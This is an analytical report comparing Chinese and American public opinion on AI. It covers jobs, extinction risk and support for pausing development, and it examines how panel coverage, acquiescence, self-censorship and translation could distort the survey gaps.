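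Pessimism in the US may not have risen steadily between Pew's two surveys. Ipsos' *Fewer think AI is coming for white collar jobs* reports that many more Americans in late 2025 than a year earlier thought AI would improve job prospects for white-collar workers, blue-collar workers and themselves. Americans also became more excited about AI products in 2025, then less excited in 2026. Pew has no data on job expectations between 2024 and 2026, so it would have missed a brief improvement.

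AI experts are less pessimistic than the public about the number of jobs. When Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the US in 2024, 39% expected fewer jobs over 20 years and 19% expected more, according to Stanford HAI. The two groups differ more on how people do their work, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they knew more about the technology but had more reason to like it.

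Among American workers, education affects hopes for AI at work more than fears about it. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) reports a poll of 1,533 adults, conducted in June 2026 for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative. Nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five workers with a high school education or less. Unemployed people were more likely than those with jobs to say that AI was already harming their line of work.

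## Concern about extinction and loss of control

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The most comparable Chinese figure is 17%, from students at two elite universities in April 2024. Differences in wording, date and respondents explain an unknown part of the gap. The gap nearly disappears when people rank AI against nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, because both Chinese students and Americans rank AI low.

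This section covers survey questions about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Pollsters mostly ask about extinction and seldom ask about loss of control on its own.

### Concern and likelihood in American polls

In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a Turkish news report. It followed a run of warnings about "rogue" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and slip out of control. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI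 could destroy humanity* (2026) described another poll, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

As with jobs, people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it, so the share is lower when pollsters ask how likely it is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The poll ran from 29 May to 3 June, before the September warnings, so opinion may also have changed in between.

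Responses also depend on how severe an event the question describes. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, while the polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about AI causing the end of the human race. In mid-2025, about 43% told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned. In early 2026, 41% said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, the second figure should be at least as high as the first unless concern had fallen. It was slightly lower, perhaps because mentioning AI brings a particular danger to mind.

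Concern among Americans has not risen steadily. In 2023, YouGov found that nearly half were concerned about AI ending humanity. The mid-2025 figure was no higher, although it had risen since March 2025. Concern has become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. The share among conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%.

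In the 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Concern about nuclear weapons was almost the same in both groups, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything. This makes it harder to explain Chinese people's calm about AI by their widespread use of it at work.

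Most Americans who fear for humanity may not be thinking of a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose people and 33% chose agents. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would count towards the 73% without believing that AI will escape human control. Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

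### Ranking AI against other dangers

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three disasters from a list that were "most likely to cause human extinction". YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI was about level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%).

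The 16% and the 43% come from the same company and the same summer, and they don't contradict each other, because a respondent can worry about six dangers but pick only three. The limit affects some groups more than others. Among Democrats, 56% picked climate change and 12% picked AI, while among Republicans the figures were 12% and 18%. A Democrat who picked climate change and nuclear war had only one pick left. Ranking questions therefore measure concern about AI relative to other fears, and they can miss a real increase in that concern if the other fears grow too.

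Western Europeans answered much like Americans. Across the nine Western countries in the YouGov study, between 9% and 16% of respondents put AI among their three choices, and between 53% and 65% included nuclear war. The American figure for AI was 16%, and no European public in the study exceeded it.

Listing possible causes of extinction in a survey question can also suggest them to respondents. To avoid this, Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) used an open question, asking British respondents for the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. The non-profit think tank estimates that only 9% of British adults would name AI, even though the government had held an international summit on AI safety in 2023. About as many would name natural disasters (10%), and more would name climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons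 of mass destruction (42%), and pandemics (37%).

British concern about AI reacts to the news. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* covers the spring of 2023, when AI scientists and executives publicly compared the risk from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear war. AI was still far behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as a perceived threat to human survival, but 64% of Britons wanted the government to develop realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, 20 points more than a year earlier. After another week of warnings in September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in worry.

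AI ranks even lower as a political priority. In the poll for The Argument, 6% of American voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI. The rest of the 6% presumably care about AI for other reasons, such as jobs.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

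The most detailed Chinese evidence on extinction comes from *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a report for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students between 18 and 20 April 2024, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential jobs.

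Corvino and Li recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞) platforms, which are online and open only to a university's current students. Participants received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat. The researchers checked each person's stated university and internet address to keep out outsiders, bots and people answering twice. About 60% of respondents were men, which matched the researchers' estimate of the student body, though neither university publishes the real figure.

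Many of the questions were translated or closely adapted from American polls. The table compares the students' answers with the American results that Corvino and Li cite, which come from several polls in 2022 and 2023.

| Subject | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
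| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree that it could be one | 44% think extinction by AI is likely |
| AI becoming more intelligent than humans | 50% agree that it will | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| AI's effects on the respondent's own life | 49% have little or no worry | 72% have little or no worry |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 55–82% for |
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Last | Last |

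The students were far less worried than American adults about AI threatening the human race, and 64% rejected the idea. The comparison is loose, however, because the questions differed. The report prints its question as "How worried are you" but gives the results as agreement and disagreement, while the American poll used a scale of likelihood. Students at elite universities also differ from the general public in both countries.

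The students were less worried than American adults about humanity but more worried about themselves. Only 49% of the students had little or no worry about how AI would affect their own lives, compared with 72% of American adults. Corvino and Li took the wording of that question directly from the American survey. This resembles the pattern for jobs, where Chinese workers are more likely than Americans to expect AI to replace them.

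The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, last among the causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a nearly identical question a year earlier, so this result doesn't show that the students were unusually relaxed about AI.

Corvino and Li then asked students which risks from AI worried them most. Surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 26.6% of first choices. Existential risk was second by first choices and third, behind misinformation, when the researchers counted full rankings. Students thus placed extinction among the AI risks that worried them most, even though they thought other causes were more likely to bring it about. The researchers link the concern about surveillance to the state's extensive networks of cameras and facial recognition.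 They could not tell from the ranking whether students also saw benefits in these systems.

Support for regulation was the strongest result in the survey, with 85.3% of the students agreeing that the Chinese government should regulate AI and 6% disagreeing. The students also expected AI to be beneficial, with 80% agreeing that it would do more good than harm. They seem to want the state to manage a technology they like, whereas Western calls for regulation often come from people who distrust it.

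When asked whether they agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% of the students disagreed, 25.7% agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The tendency to agree with survey statements could have inflated the support for regulation, but it cannot have produced this majority, which disagreed. Some of the 60.7% may not believe that cooperation would help, because a student who thinks AI will be dangerous either way might also have disagreed.

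The survey is now more than two and a half years old, and the paper reporting it warns that the results cannot be reliably generalized to Chinese people as a whole. Some terms also had to be replaced in translation. For example, "transformative AI" became "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能). Respondents answered anonymously but had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made some of them cautious. The answers on regulation and cooperation match government policy, so they are the most open to doubt.

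### The Chinese survey on the "pause" letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, then asked Chinese respondents about the proposal.

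Corvino and Li report that 27.4% supported the pause in the letter and another 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. The total, about a third, is close to the 35% of students who backed a pause a year later. In the United States, 51% to 61% supported a pause, depending on the poll and its wording. The two Chinese surveys had very different respondents, so their similar results make it more likely that support for a pause really was lower in China than in the United States.

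In the same survey, however, 90.8% of Chinese respondents supported making a framework for ethics, safety and governance compulsory for every large AI model used in social services. This is easy to agree with because nobody has to give anything up, whereas a pause has an obvious drawback for a country trying to catch up with American laboratories.

No pollster appears to have asked national samples in both China and the United States the same question about extinction. Corvino and Li's translated questions come closest.

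### A national survey of Chinese views on security

*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) uses a broader sample. It is published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and one of the centre's stated aims is to explain China's policy positions to the world. The online survey collected 2,000 valid responses from mainland adults in July and September 2025, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence.

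Fewer than 20% of respondents named technological development as a source of insecurity in the world. Far more named regional conflicts (61%), economic conditions (57%) and great-power competition (56%). "Technological development" is a vague label, and someone worried about AI weapons might choose "regional conflicts" instead.

Respondents also rated the threat to China from 17 security challenges, including uncontrolled general AI and super AI becoming a reality. The table gives the share who rated each of seven challenges as a very high or relatively high threat.

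| Challenge | High threat to China |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition between the US and China | 60% |
| False information and manipulation of opinion online | 42% |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% |
| Public health crises such as COVID-19 | 34% |
| Climate change | 32% |
| Uncontrolled general AI and super AI | 30% |
| Nuclear war | 25% |

Uncontrolled AI came 13th of the 17 threats by average score, yet it ranked above nuclear war, which Western publics place far ahead of AI. This may be partly because the question asked about threats to China and did not mention extinction. Respondents may also have rated nuclear war lower because they thought it improbable. Almost equal shares rated nuclear war (8.7%) and AI (8.1%) a very high threat, but more people rated nuclear war a very low threat (21%, against 14% for AI).

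In a national sample, 30% of respondents were willing to call uncontrolled AI a high threat to China's security, even though the survey sounded official. That is well above the 17% found among elite students, but the questions differ, and a person can see uncontrolled AI as a security threat without expecting it to end the human race.

The centre did not ask how AI should be governed. It came closest by asking how much room China and the US had to cooperate in various fields. Respondents saw less room for cooperation on technological innovation than on trade, exchanges between people and international security, but more than on climate change and public health.

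### Why China has few public "doomers"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. In the United States and Britain, such people write bestselling books, run campaign groups and testify to legislators. China has no prominent movement of this kind, and observers disagree about why.

One explanation is that fewer Chinese people expect AI to become powerful enough to threaten anyone. Half of the students Corvino and Li surveyed thought AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans, compared with two-thirds of American adults. The Center for Long-term AI found that 76% of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" (强人工智能) was achievable, but most of them did not expect it before 2050. People who think a danger is decades away have little reason to campaign against it now. But these expectations can't fully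 explain the difference, because three times as many of Corvino and Li's respondents expected AI to become more intelligent than humans as thought it could threaten humans.

A second view is that fear of extinction is a preoccupation of rich countries. Corvino and Li note that some observers go further and see Western "doomerism" as a possible attempt to hold back technology in the developing world. This suspicion has an obvious basis in China, because American laboratories were ahead when the pause letter appeared and a pause would have preserved their lead. In the 2025 Tsinghua survey, 79% of students thought the US was trying to contain China's development. But 61% doubted that AI could be safe without American cooperation, which suggests that most did not dismiss safety as an American trick.

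A third explanation is political. The government promotes AI and restricts independent organising, so a Chinese campaign to halt AI development would oppose official policy and risk its organisers' freedom. Citizens may have the fear without joining or starting a campaign. The Tsinghua figure of 30% fits this account, since rating a threat in a questionnaire is much less risky than starting a movement.

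The Chinese and Western publics may also differ less in opinion than in activism. Only about 2% of American voters both think extinction is likely and count AI among their top issues, so the Western movement also rests on a small minority. Free media, private donors and elections allow that minority to be heard, while a Chinese minority of the same size would be almost invisible.

Some of China's leading scientists warn that AI could be catastrophic. Zeng Yi, the professor who runs the Center for Long-term AI, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. That year, he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, Zhang and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote an article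 in the journal *Science* with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI.

These scientists address officials and foreign colleagues more than the Chinese public, and such joint statements have become a channel of diplomacy. In the West, similar warnings reach voters through the press, and polls often follow within weeks, as Quinnipiac's did. In 2024, a student at Yao and Zhang's university could still have ranked AI last. Tsinghua students reported greater knowledge of AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to think it would surpass human intelligence.

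Chinese leaders have begun to act on AI safety without much public pressure. In July 2024, three months after the student survey, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight. Corvino and Li judged at the time that state funding for safety research was still weak.

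## How far the survey differences can be trusted

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 33% of Americans said that AI products make them excited. Part of that 50-point gap may come from the survey itself. The Chinese panel may leave out people with different views, and its members may tend to agree with any statement they are shown. They may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble, and the Chinese wording may not mean quite the same as the English.

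Nobody appears to have measured these errors for Chinese survey questions about AI. But researchers have measured similar errors on other subjects in China, and arithmetic shows how large each error would have to be to account for a gap between the surveys.

### People the panel misses

Online panels in China lean towards younger, more urban and more educated people, and often contain too many Communist Party members, according to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025). Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, adds that some panel members are in effect professional survey-takers who may rush through the questions, and that bots are a growing problem.

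Pollsters try to correct unbalanced samples by weighting the answers. If people over 60 make up 10% of the sample but 20% of the population, each of their answers counts double. This works only when the older people in the panel think like the older people outside it, and a retired teacher who fills in surveys on her phone may have little in common with a retired farmer who doesn't. Weighting also can't correct for groups that are missing altogether, and Truex has never seen a survey that adequately covers Tibetans or Uyghurs.

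Surveys that include too few poorer people probably make China look keener on AI than it is, since poorer Chinese respondents to Edelman's poll were more likely to expect AI to leave them behind. Including too few older people seems to matter less, because older Chinese respondents to the same poll trusted AI almost as much as younger ones.

Ipsos's figure for excitement about AI products is 83% in China, compared with 33% for Americans. Even if its panel represented only half of Chinese adults, a harsh assumption because roughly four in five people in China use the internet, the national figure would be at least 41.5%. That minimum assumes that nobody in the other half is excited. If the other half were as excited as Americans, the figure would be 58%. Coverage alone can't account for the whole gap unless the panel represents fewer than 40% of adults and nobody else is excited.

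The panel's limited coverage could more easily explain the gap on job replacement. If the panel represents half of Chinese workers, and none of the other half think AI is likely to take their job, the Chinese figure falls from 52% to 26%, one point above the American 25%. If a tenth of the other half expect to be replaced, the figure is 31%, and if a fifth do, it is 36%. If the panel represents only two in five workers and 7% of the rest expect to be replaced, the Chinese figure matches the American one.

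The gap is probably smaller than 27 points, but it probably doesn't disappear. For it to disappear, the figure would have to be close to zero across all the Chinese workers under-represented in such panels, which is hard to believe. It could be very low among farmers, who make up more than a fifth of Chinese workers, since a vegetable grower in Henan may see no way for software to take over the field. But factory workers, drivers and couriers are also under-represented, and many of them have seen robots at work.

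The difference in expectations for the national job market is less sensitive to the views of people missing from the Chinese survey. A worse job market was expected by 25% of Chinese respondents and 55% of Americans. For the Chinese share to reach 55%, 85% of the half missing from the sample would have to expect a worse job market.

Random answers from careless respondents and bots cause a different error, pulling every percentage towards the figure that chance would give. That figure is about 50% for an agree-or-disagree statement, so random clicking would make Chinese excitement look lower than it is. On job replacement, at most half of the possible answers count as "likely", so random clicking couldn't have lifted the Chinese figure from 25% to 52%.

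The University of Melbourne team, which also surveyed people online, still found differences between countries after it controlled for age and education, according to Stanford HAI. These controls can correct for a panel that has too many young graduates, but not for the absence of villagers who would never join one, whatever their age.

### Agreeing with whatever the survey states

The Chinese answers to the 2026 Ipsos survey show a sign of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which can come from politeness, haste or a lack of strong views. In China, 79% of respondents agreed that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share of any Asia-Pacific country in Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026). But 52% also agreed with the conflicting statement that they trust AI tools and so do not check their work. Ipsos' *Asia leads the world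 in AI optimism* (2026) presents this second result as half of Chinese users not checking.

Those two shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of Chinese respondents must have agreed with both statements. The American shares, 49% and 23%, add up to 72%, so possibly no American respondent agreed with both. Agreeing with both isn't strictly contradictory, since someone may distrust a chatbot's medical advice and never check its translations, but it would be odd for so many people to have drawn that distinction.

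Only 40% of Chinese respondents, however, agreed that AI products make them nervous, so at most 40% can have agreed with every statement. Suppose that 31% did and the other 69% answered sincerely. The first group accounts for 31 of the 83 percentage points for excitement. The remaining 52 points come from the sincere group, so about 75% of that group are excited. By the same reasoning, only 13% of them are nervous.

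At most 40% of Chinese respondents could be agreeing with every statement, because otherwise more would have said they were nervous. Even at 40%, about 72% of the other respondents would be excited, more than twice the American figure. A milder tendency to agree, adding a few points to every statement, would change the results less. Acquiescence therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap in excitement and understates the gap in nervousness.

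The Ipsos questions about jobs do not ask people whether they agree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing should have little effect on the answers. Hasty respondents may still favour whichever answer comes first.

Respondents who agree only with pleasant statements would pass the check on nervousness, because they would say that AI excites them and deny that it makes them nervous, whatever they felt. They could have political reasons to answer this way.

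### Giving the safe answer

Truex passes on another scholar's warning that some Chinese respondents look for the standard answer to a survey question, as students do in exams on Party ideology. Respondents also do not know who will read their replies, so they may answer cautiously, though Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble for a survey answer.

Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their opinions in surveys. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran several on 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. They asked one group how many of the following they trusted: their neighbours, their schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. A second group got the same list plus the central government. Respondents gave only a number, so nobody could tell which items an individual trusted. If the first group trusted 2.1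 items on average and the second 2.9, the difference of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of people trusted the central government. Nicholson and Huang then compared their estimates with the answers to a direct question.

The table shows the main results of list experiments in China. The first row comes from a face-to-face national survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, whose figures Nicholson and Huang cite, and the last comes from an online experiment that Truex describes.

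| Subject | Plain question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the central government, 2012–13 | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Trust in local government, 2018 | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Trust in the central government, 2018 | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Ending the presidential term limit, 2018 | 59.6% | about 37% | 22.6 |
| Support for Xi Jinping, 2020 | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

The gap is larger for more politically sensitive questions. People hid little of their opinion of local government, but much more of their opinion of a constitutional change that allowed Xi to stay in power indefinitely. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, a 2018 working paper by Robinson and Tannenberg, estimated that people overstated their support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points, and Truex gives their later estimate as about 25. The *Errata* to Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020),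 a review of the method, gives an average overstatement of 14.2 points across 21 list experiments in authoritarian countries. In a new case, the true figure has a 50% chance of being between 4.5 and 23.9 points.

Online panels may attract many of the people who overstate most. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most overstatement among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government and people with low incomes did not, perhaps because richer people have more to lose.

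The poor and the old seem less likely to answer survey questions. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* examines how often people choose "don't know" or refuse to answer. About a tenth of Chinese respondents seemed unwilling to reveal their attitudes to the regime. Refusals were more common among women, rural residents and people with little education, while respondents born in the late 1980s and early 1990s refused about as rarely as people in Western democracies. Naming the Party as the survey's sponsor did not change the answers, though that may only be because people assume the state can read every survey.

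Some scholars doubt that list experiments measure concealment accurately. Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that list experiments in Russia from late 2020 to mid-2022 made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than opinion polls did. When they tried lists with harmless items, those estimates were also too low. An earlier test, described by the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, used Fidel Castro as the harmless item because Russians have no reason to lie about him. The list estimate of his support was still nine points below the 60% he received when people were asked directly. People may undercount when a list is longer. If Chinese respondents do the same, most of the 13.7-point gap on the central government could be an artefact.

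Large gaps between direct questions and list experiments also occur in democracies. In Japan, 45.1% of people agreed that "the mass media are harmful to society" when asked directly, but University of Osaka researchers estimated 29.7% from a list experiment (Asia Research News, 2026). People in Japan don't risk police punishment for liking newspapers, so a 15-point gap need not come from repression.

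### Whether AI is a sensitive subject

No published list experiment seems to have tested Chinese attitudes to AI. The closest evidence is from Beijing, where Dai (2014) found that people censor themselves on fundamental political questions but are more candid about economic ones. Questions about translation apps or self-driving taxis seem closer to economics than to politics. But the government has made AI a national project and set targets for its use, so criticizing AI might be less safe than praising it.

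Subtracting the average overstatement of 14.2 points leaves Chinese excitement at about 69%. The largest estimate of overstatement that Nicholson and Huang cite for trust in the national leadership is 28 points. People seem unlikely to conceal more about AI than about the country's leaders, and subtracting 28 points still leaves excitement at 55%, 22 points above the US.

Self-censorship would have the opposite effect on answers about job replacement. The official message is that AI will bring growth and new kinds of work, so the safe answer for worried employees is that AI is unlikely to replace them. If some Chinese workers hid their fears, the true figure would be higher than 52%.

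The job-market question is the most exposed to self-censorship, because saying that work will become scarcer comes close to criticising the government's management of the economy. China's suspension of its youth unemployment figures in 2023 suggests that the subject is sensitive, and censors remove some gloomy posts about jobs. Adding 14 points to correct for self-censorship raises the Chinese share of pessimists from 25% to 39%, and adding 28 points raises it to 53%, almost the American 55%. The smaller correction is more realistic, and it still leaves the Chinese share well below the American one.

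A list experiment on AI would need a large sample to be useful. The method is imprecise because it compares the averages of two groups and gets little information from each person. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is more accurate than a direct question only if misreporting exceeds 5.6 percentage points. If Chinese people misreport their views of AI by only three or four points, Ipsos was right to ask them directly.

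### Wording and translation

People's answers to survey questions about AI depend on what they think "AI" means. Before adding AI to its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK about its draft questions. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that most took AI to mean chatbots and forgot about search engines and smart devices. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup replaced it with common uses and the names of tools familiar in each country.

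Gallup did not hold interviews in China, but if people there also think of familiar products when asked about AI, Chinese and American respondents picture different ones. According to S&P Global, DeepSeek and Doubao dominate the Chinese market and ChatGPT leads the American one. A Chinese respondent may think of a free assistant from a state-supported domestic company, while an American may think of a firm she has read about in connection with lawsuits and layoffs. Both would be answering honestly about "products and services using artificial intelligence", so the difference in opinion would be real, but it would partly concern the companies rather than the technology.

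Gallup also tested a question asking whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried", and many refused to choose. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant was not personally worried but felt some worry for people early in their careers. Gallup now asks about each emotion separately, much as Ipsos does with excitement and nervousness.

Words for emotions are harder to translate than words for products. The dictionary equivalent of "nervous" is 紧张 (*jinzhang*), which suggests the tension before an exam or an interview. Ordinary worry is 担心 (*danxin*), and 焦虑 (*jiaolü*) is a more lasting anxiety. Someone who worries about her job may well agree that AI makes her 担心 but disagree that it makes her 紧张, so a questionnaire that uses 紧张 would understate Chinese concern.

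"Excited" is similarly hard to translate. 兴奋 (*xingfen*) is a strong, almost physical excitement, while 期待 (*qidai*) means looking forward to something and is much easier to agree with.

The Melbourne team translated its questionnaire back into English, which catches mistakes but not differences in tone, since 紧张 translates back as "nervous" even if the two words feel different. Translation matters less for trends. If Ipsos kept the same Chinese wording from 2024 to 2026, translation doesn't explain the rise in nervousness from 34% to 40%.

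A second way to limit the problem is to start from Western questions, as the survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students often did. When a reader of *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, an online post about that survey, doubted that the results were comparable, a commenter replied that the translated questions allowed a direct comparison. The commenter conceded that framing could sometimes explain why Chinese respondents report less concern, and that much less data exists for China. The comparison is direct only where the questions kept the American wording and scale.

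Ipsos asked Chinese and American workers about the same five-year period, so the time horizon can't explain why their answers differ. But comparing a five-year Chinese figure with Pew's twenty-year American figure is unwise because the horizons differ.

The wording of a finding can change how it compares with other surveys. S&P Global found that 47% of Chinese and 45% of American internet users were afraid of losing their job to AI, but in its summary it describes them as agreeing that AI "might replace their jobs", which leaves out the fear. Someone who reads only the summary would conclude that Ipsos and S&P Global contradict each other.

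Both companies surveyed Chinese people online, so their panels are a poor explanation for the different results. Online samples in China don't produce the Ipsos result on every question about AI and work. That result seems to depend on asking people for a forecast.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, complicates the test because S&P Global asked people whether they agreed with one. If 31% of Chinese respondents would agree with anything, only about 23% of the rest are afraid, half the American figure. Chinese people could then be less afraid than Americans even though the two countries' results were equal. But South Koreans and Indians agreed far more often than the Chinese in the same research, so a general Asian habit of agreeing is not enough to explain the answers.

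"Afraid" is ambiguous in English too, because "I am afraid that" can express regret as well as fear, and a Chinese translator has to choose one meaning.

### The differences that survive

The table adjusts for the two errors that are easiest to quantify. The coverage column is calculated as if the panel represented half of the relevant population and everyone else gave whichever answer shrinks the gap most. The self-censorship column moves the Chinese figure 14 points away from the safe answer.

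| Ipsos 2026 | US | China | China, worst case for coverage | China, corrected for self-censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 33% | 83% | 41.5% | 69% |
| AI products make me nervous | 64% | 40% | 70% | 54% |
| AI is likely to replace my job | 25% | 52% | 26% | 66% |
| AI will make the job market worse | 55% | 25% | 62.5% | 39% |

The difference in excitement is the most reliable. China's figure would come close to the US figure only if both errors applied at once. With the corrected figure of 69% among panel members and no excitement among everyone else, the average would be 34.5%. Under the less extreme assumption that half of the people outside the panel are excited, the national figure would be about 60%.

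Edelman found a gap in the same direction when it asked whether people embrace greater use of AI. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports that Chinese respondents were also more likely to believe that AI can help with climate change, mental health and poverty. Edelman's poll helps address doubts about Ipsos's wording but not about its coverage, because Edelman also surveyed people online. Chinese people are almost certainly more excited about AI than Americans, but the true gap is probably smaller than 50 points.

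Among workers who are online, Chinese people are about twice as likely as Americans to expect AI to take their job. Acquiescence (the tendency to agree with survey statements) and self-censorship do not fully account for this difference, and correcting for self-censorship would widen it. However, the ratio for all workers, including those who are offline, may well be lower.

The evidence for Chinese optimism about the national job market is less secure than the evidence for excitement about AI. After the 14-point correction, 71% of the people outside the panel would have to be pessimists for China to be as pessimistic as the US. That is unlikely but possible, because a panel misses many rural and low-paid workers. The direction of the difference probably holds, but the 25% figure for Chinese pessimists is likely too low.

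The gap in nervousness is the least secure of the four. It is only 24 points wide, the correction for self-censorship removes more than half of it, and a different Chinese word for "nervous" could remove some of the rest. Acquiescence would have had the opposite effect, narrowing the gap by inflating the Chinese figure of 40%. Even if that figure were exact, low nervousness wouldn't distinguish China from the West, because Germany is at 41%.

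This kind of arithmetic can't make the figures on human extinction comparable, because the Chinese respondents were a small group of elite students and the Americans were adults who answered on a different scale. Chinese people may be less worried about extinction than Americans, but these figures can't show by how much.

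## Why Chinese respondents report more optimism

Chinese respondents are more excited about AI than Americans and less likely to expect a worse job market, but about twice as likely to expect AI to take their own job. Most explanations of Chinese optimism leave out this last expectation, which is the hardest to reconcile with the others.

Observers have offered six main explanations, based mostly on history and interviews. A few researchers have compared attitudes across countries statistically, but they modelled whether people accept or approve of AI, not what people expect for their jobs. The table shows what each explanation predicts about Chinese respondents compared with Americans.

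| Explanation | More excited about AI | More likely to expect to lose own job | Less likely to expect a worse job market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of growth alongside disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory of the layoffs of the 1990s | Yes, out of fear of falling behind | Yes | Only if they think the country gains from their loss |
| More physical work | No clear effect | No, less likely | Yes |
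| Trust in government and national pride | Yes | No | Yes |
| More daily use of AI | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
| State media | Yes | Depends on the message | Yes |

### Growth alongside disruption

China's GDP per head grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while in the US it roughly doubled. Whole industries disappeared in China, but most people ended up much richer and in better jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan guesses that this history taught Chinese leaders that job losses would mostly resolve themselves as long as the economy kept growing, and that this is why they worried so little about AI and employment until recently. He also guesses that many ordinary people felt much the same.

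The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) gives the example of the technology writer Afra Wang's grandmother. Buying a clock so that her children could get to school on time meant a five-hour walk. She now has a smartphone and an online shopping habit, and delivery drones fly above her flat.

This explanation fits all the findings in the table. A worker who has moved from a farm to a factory to a delivery platform may well expect that his current job will disappear and that he will find another.

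Economic growth also fits the optimism of some of China's neighbours. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 84% of Chinese respondents said AI products made them excited, and FlowingData (2026) gives 80% for Indonesia, 79% for Thailand and 77% for Malaysia. All three have grown much richer since 1980, though more slowly than China. None of them had China's state-sector layoffs, its media controls or a national champion like DeepSeek. Unless each country became enthusiastic for its own reasons, those features can explain only the four to seven points by which China exceeds the other three.

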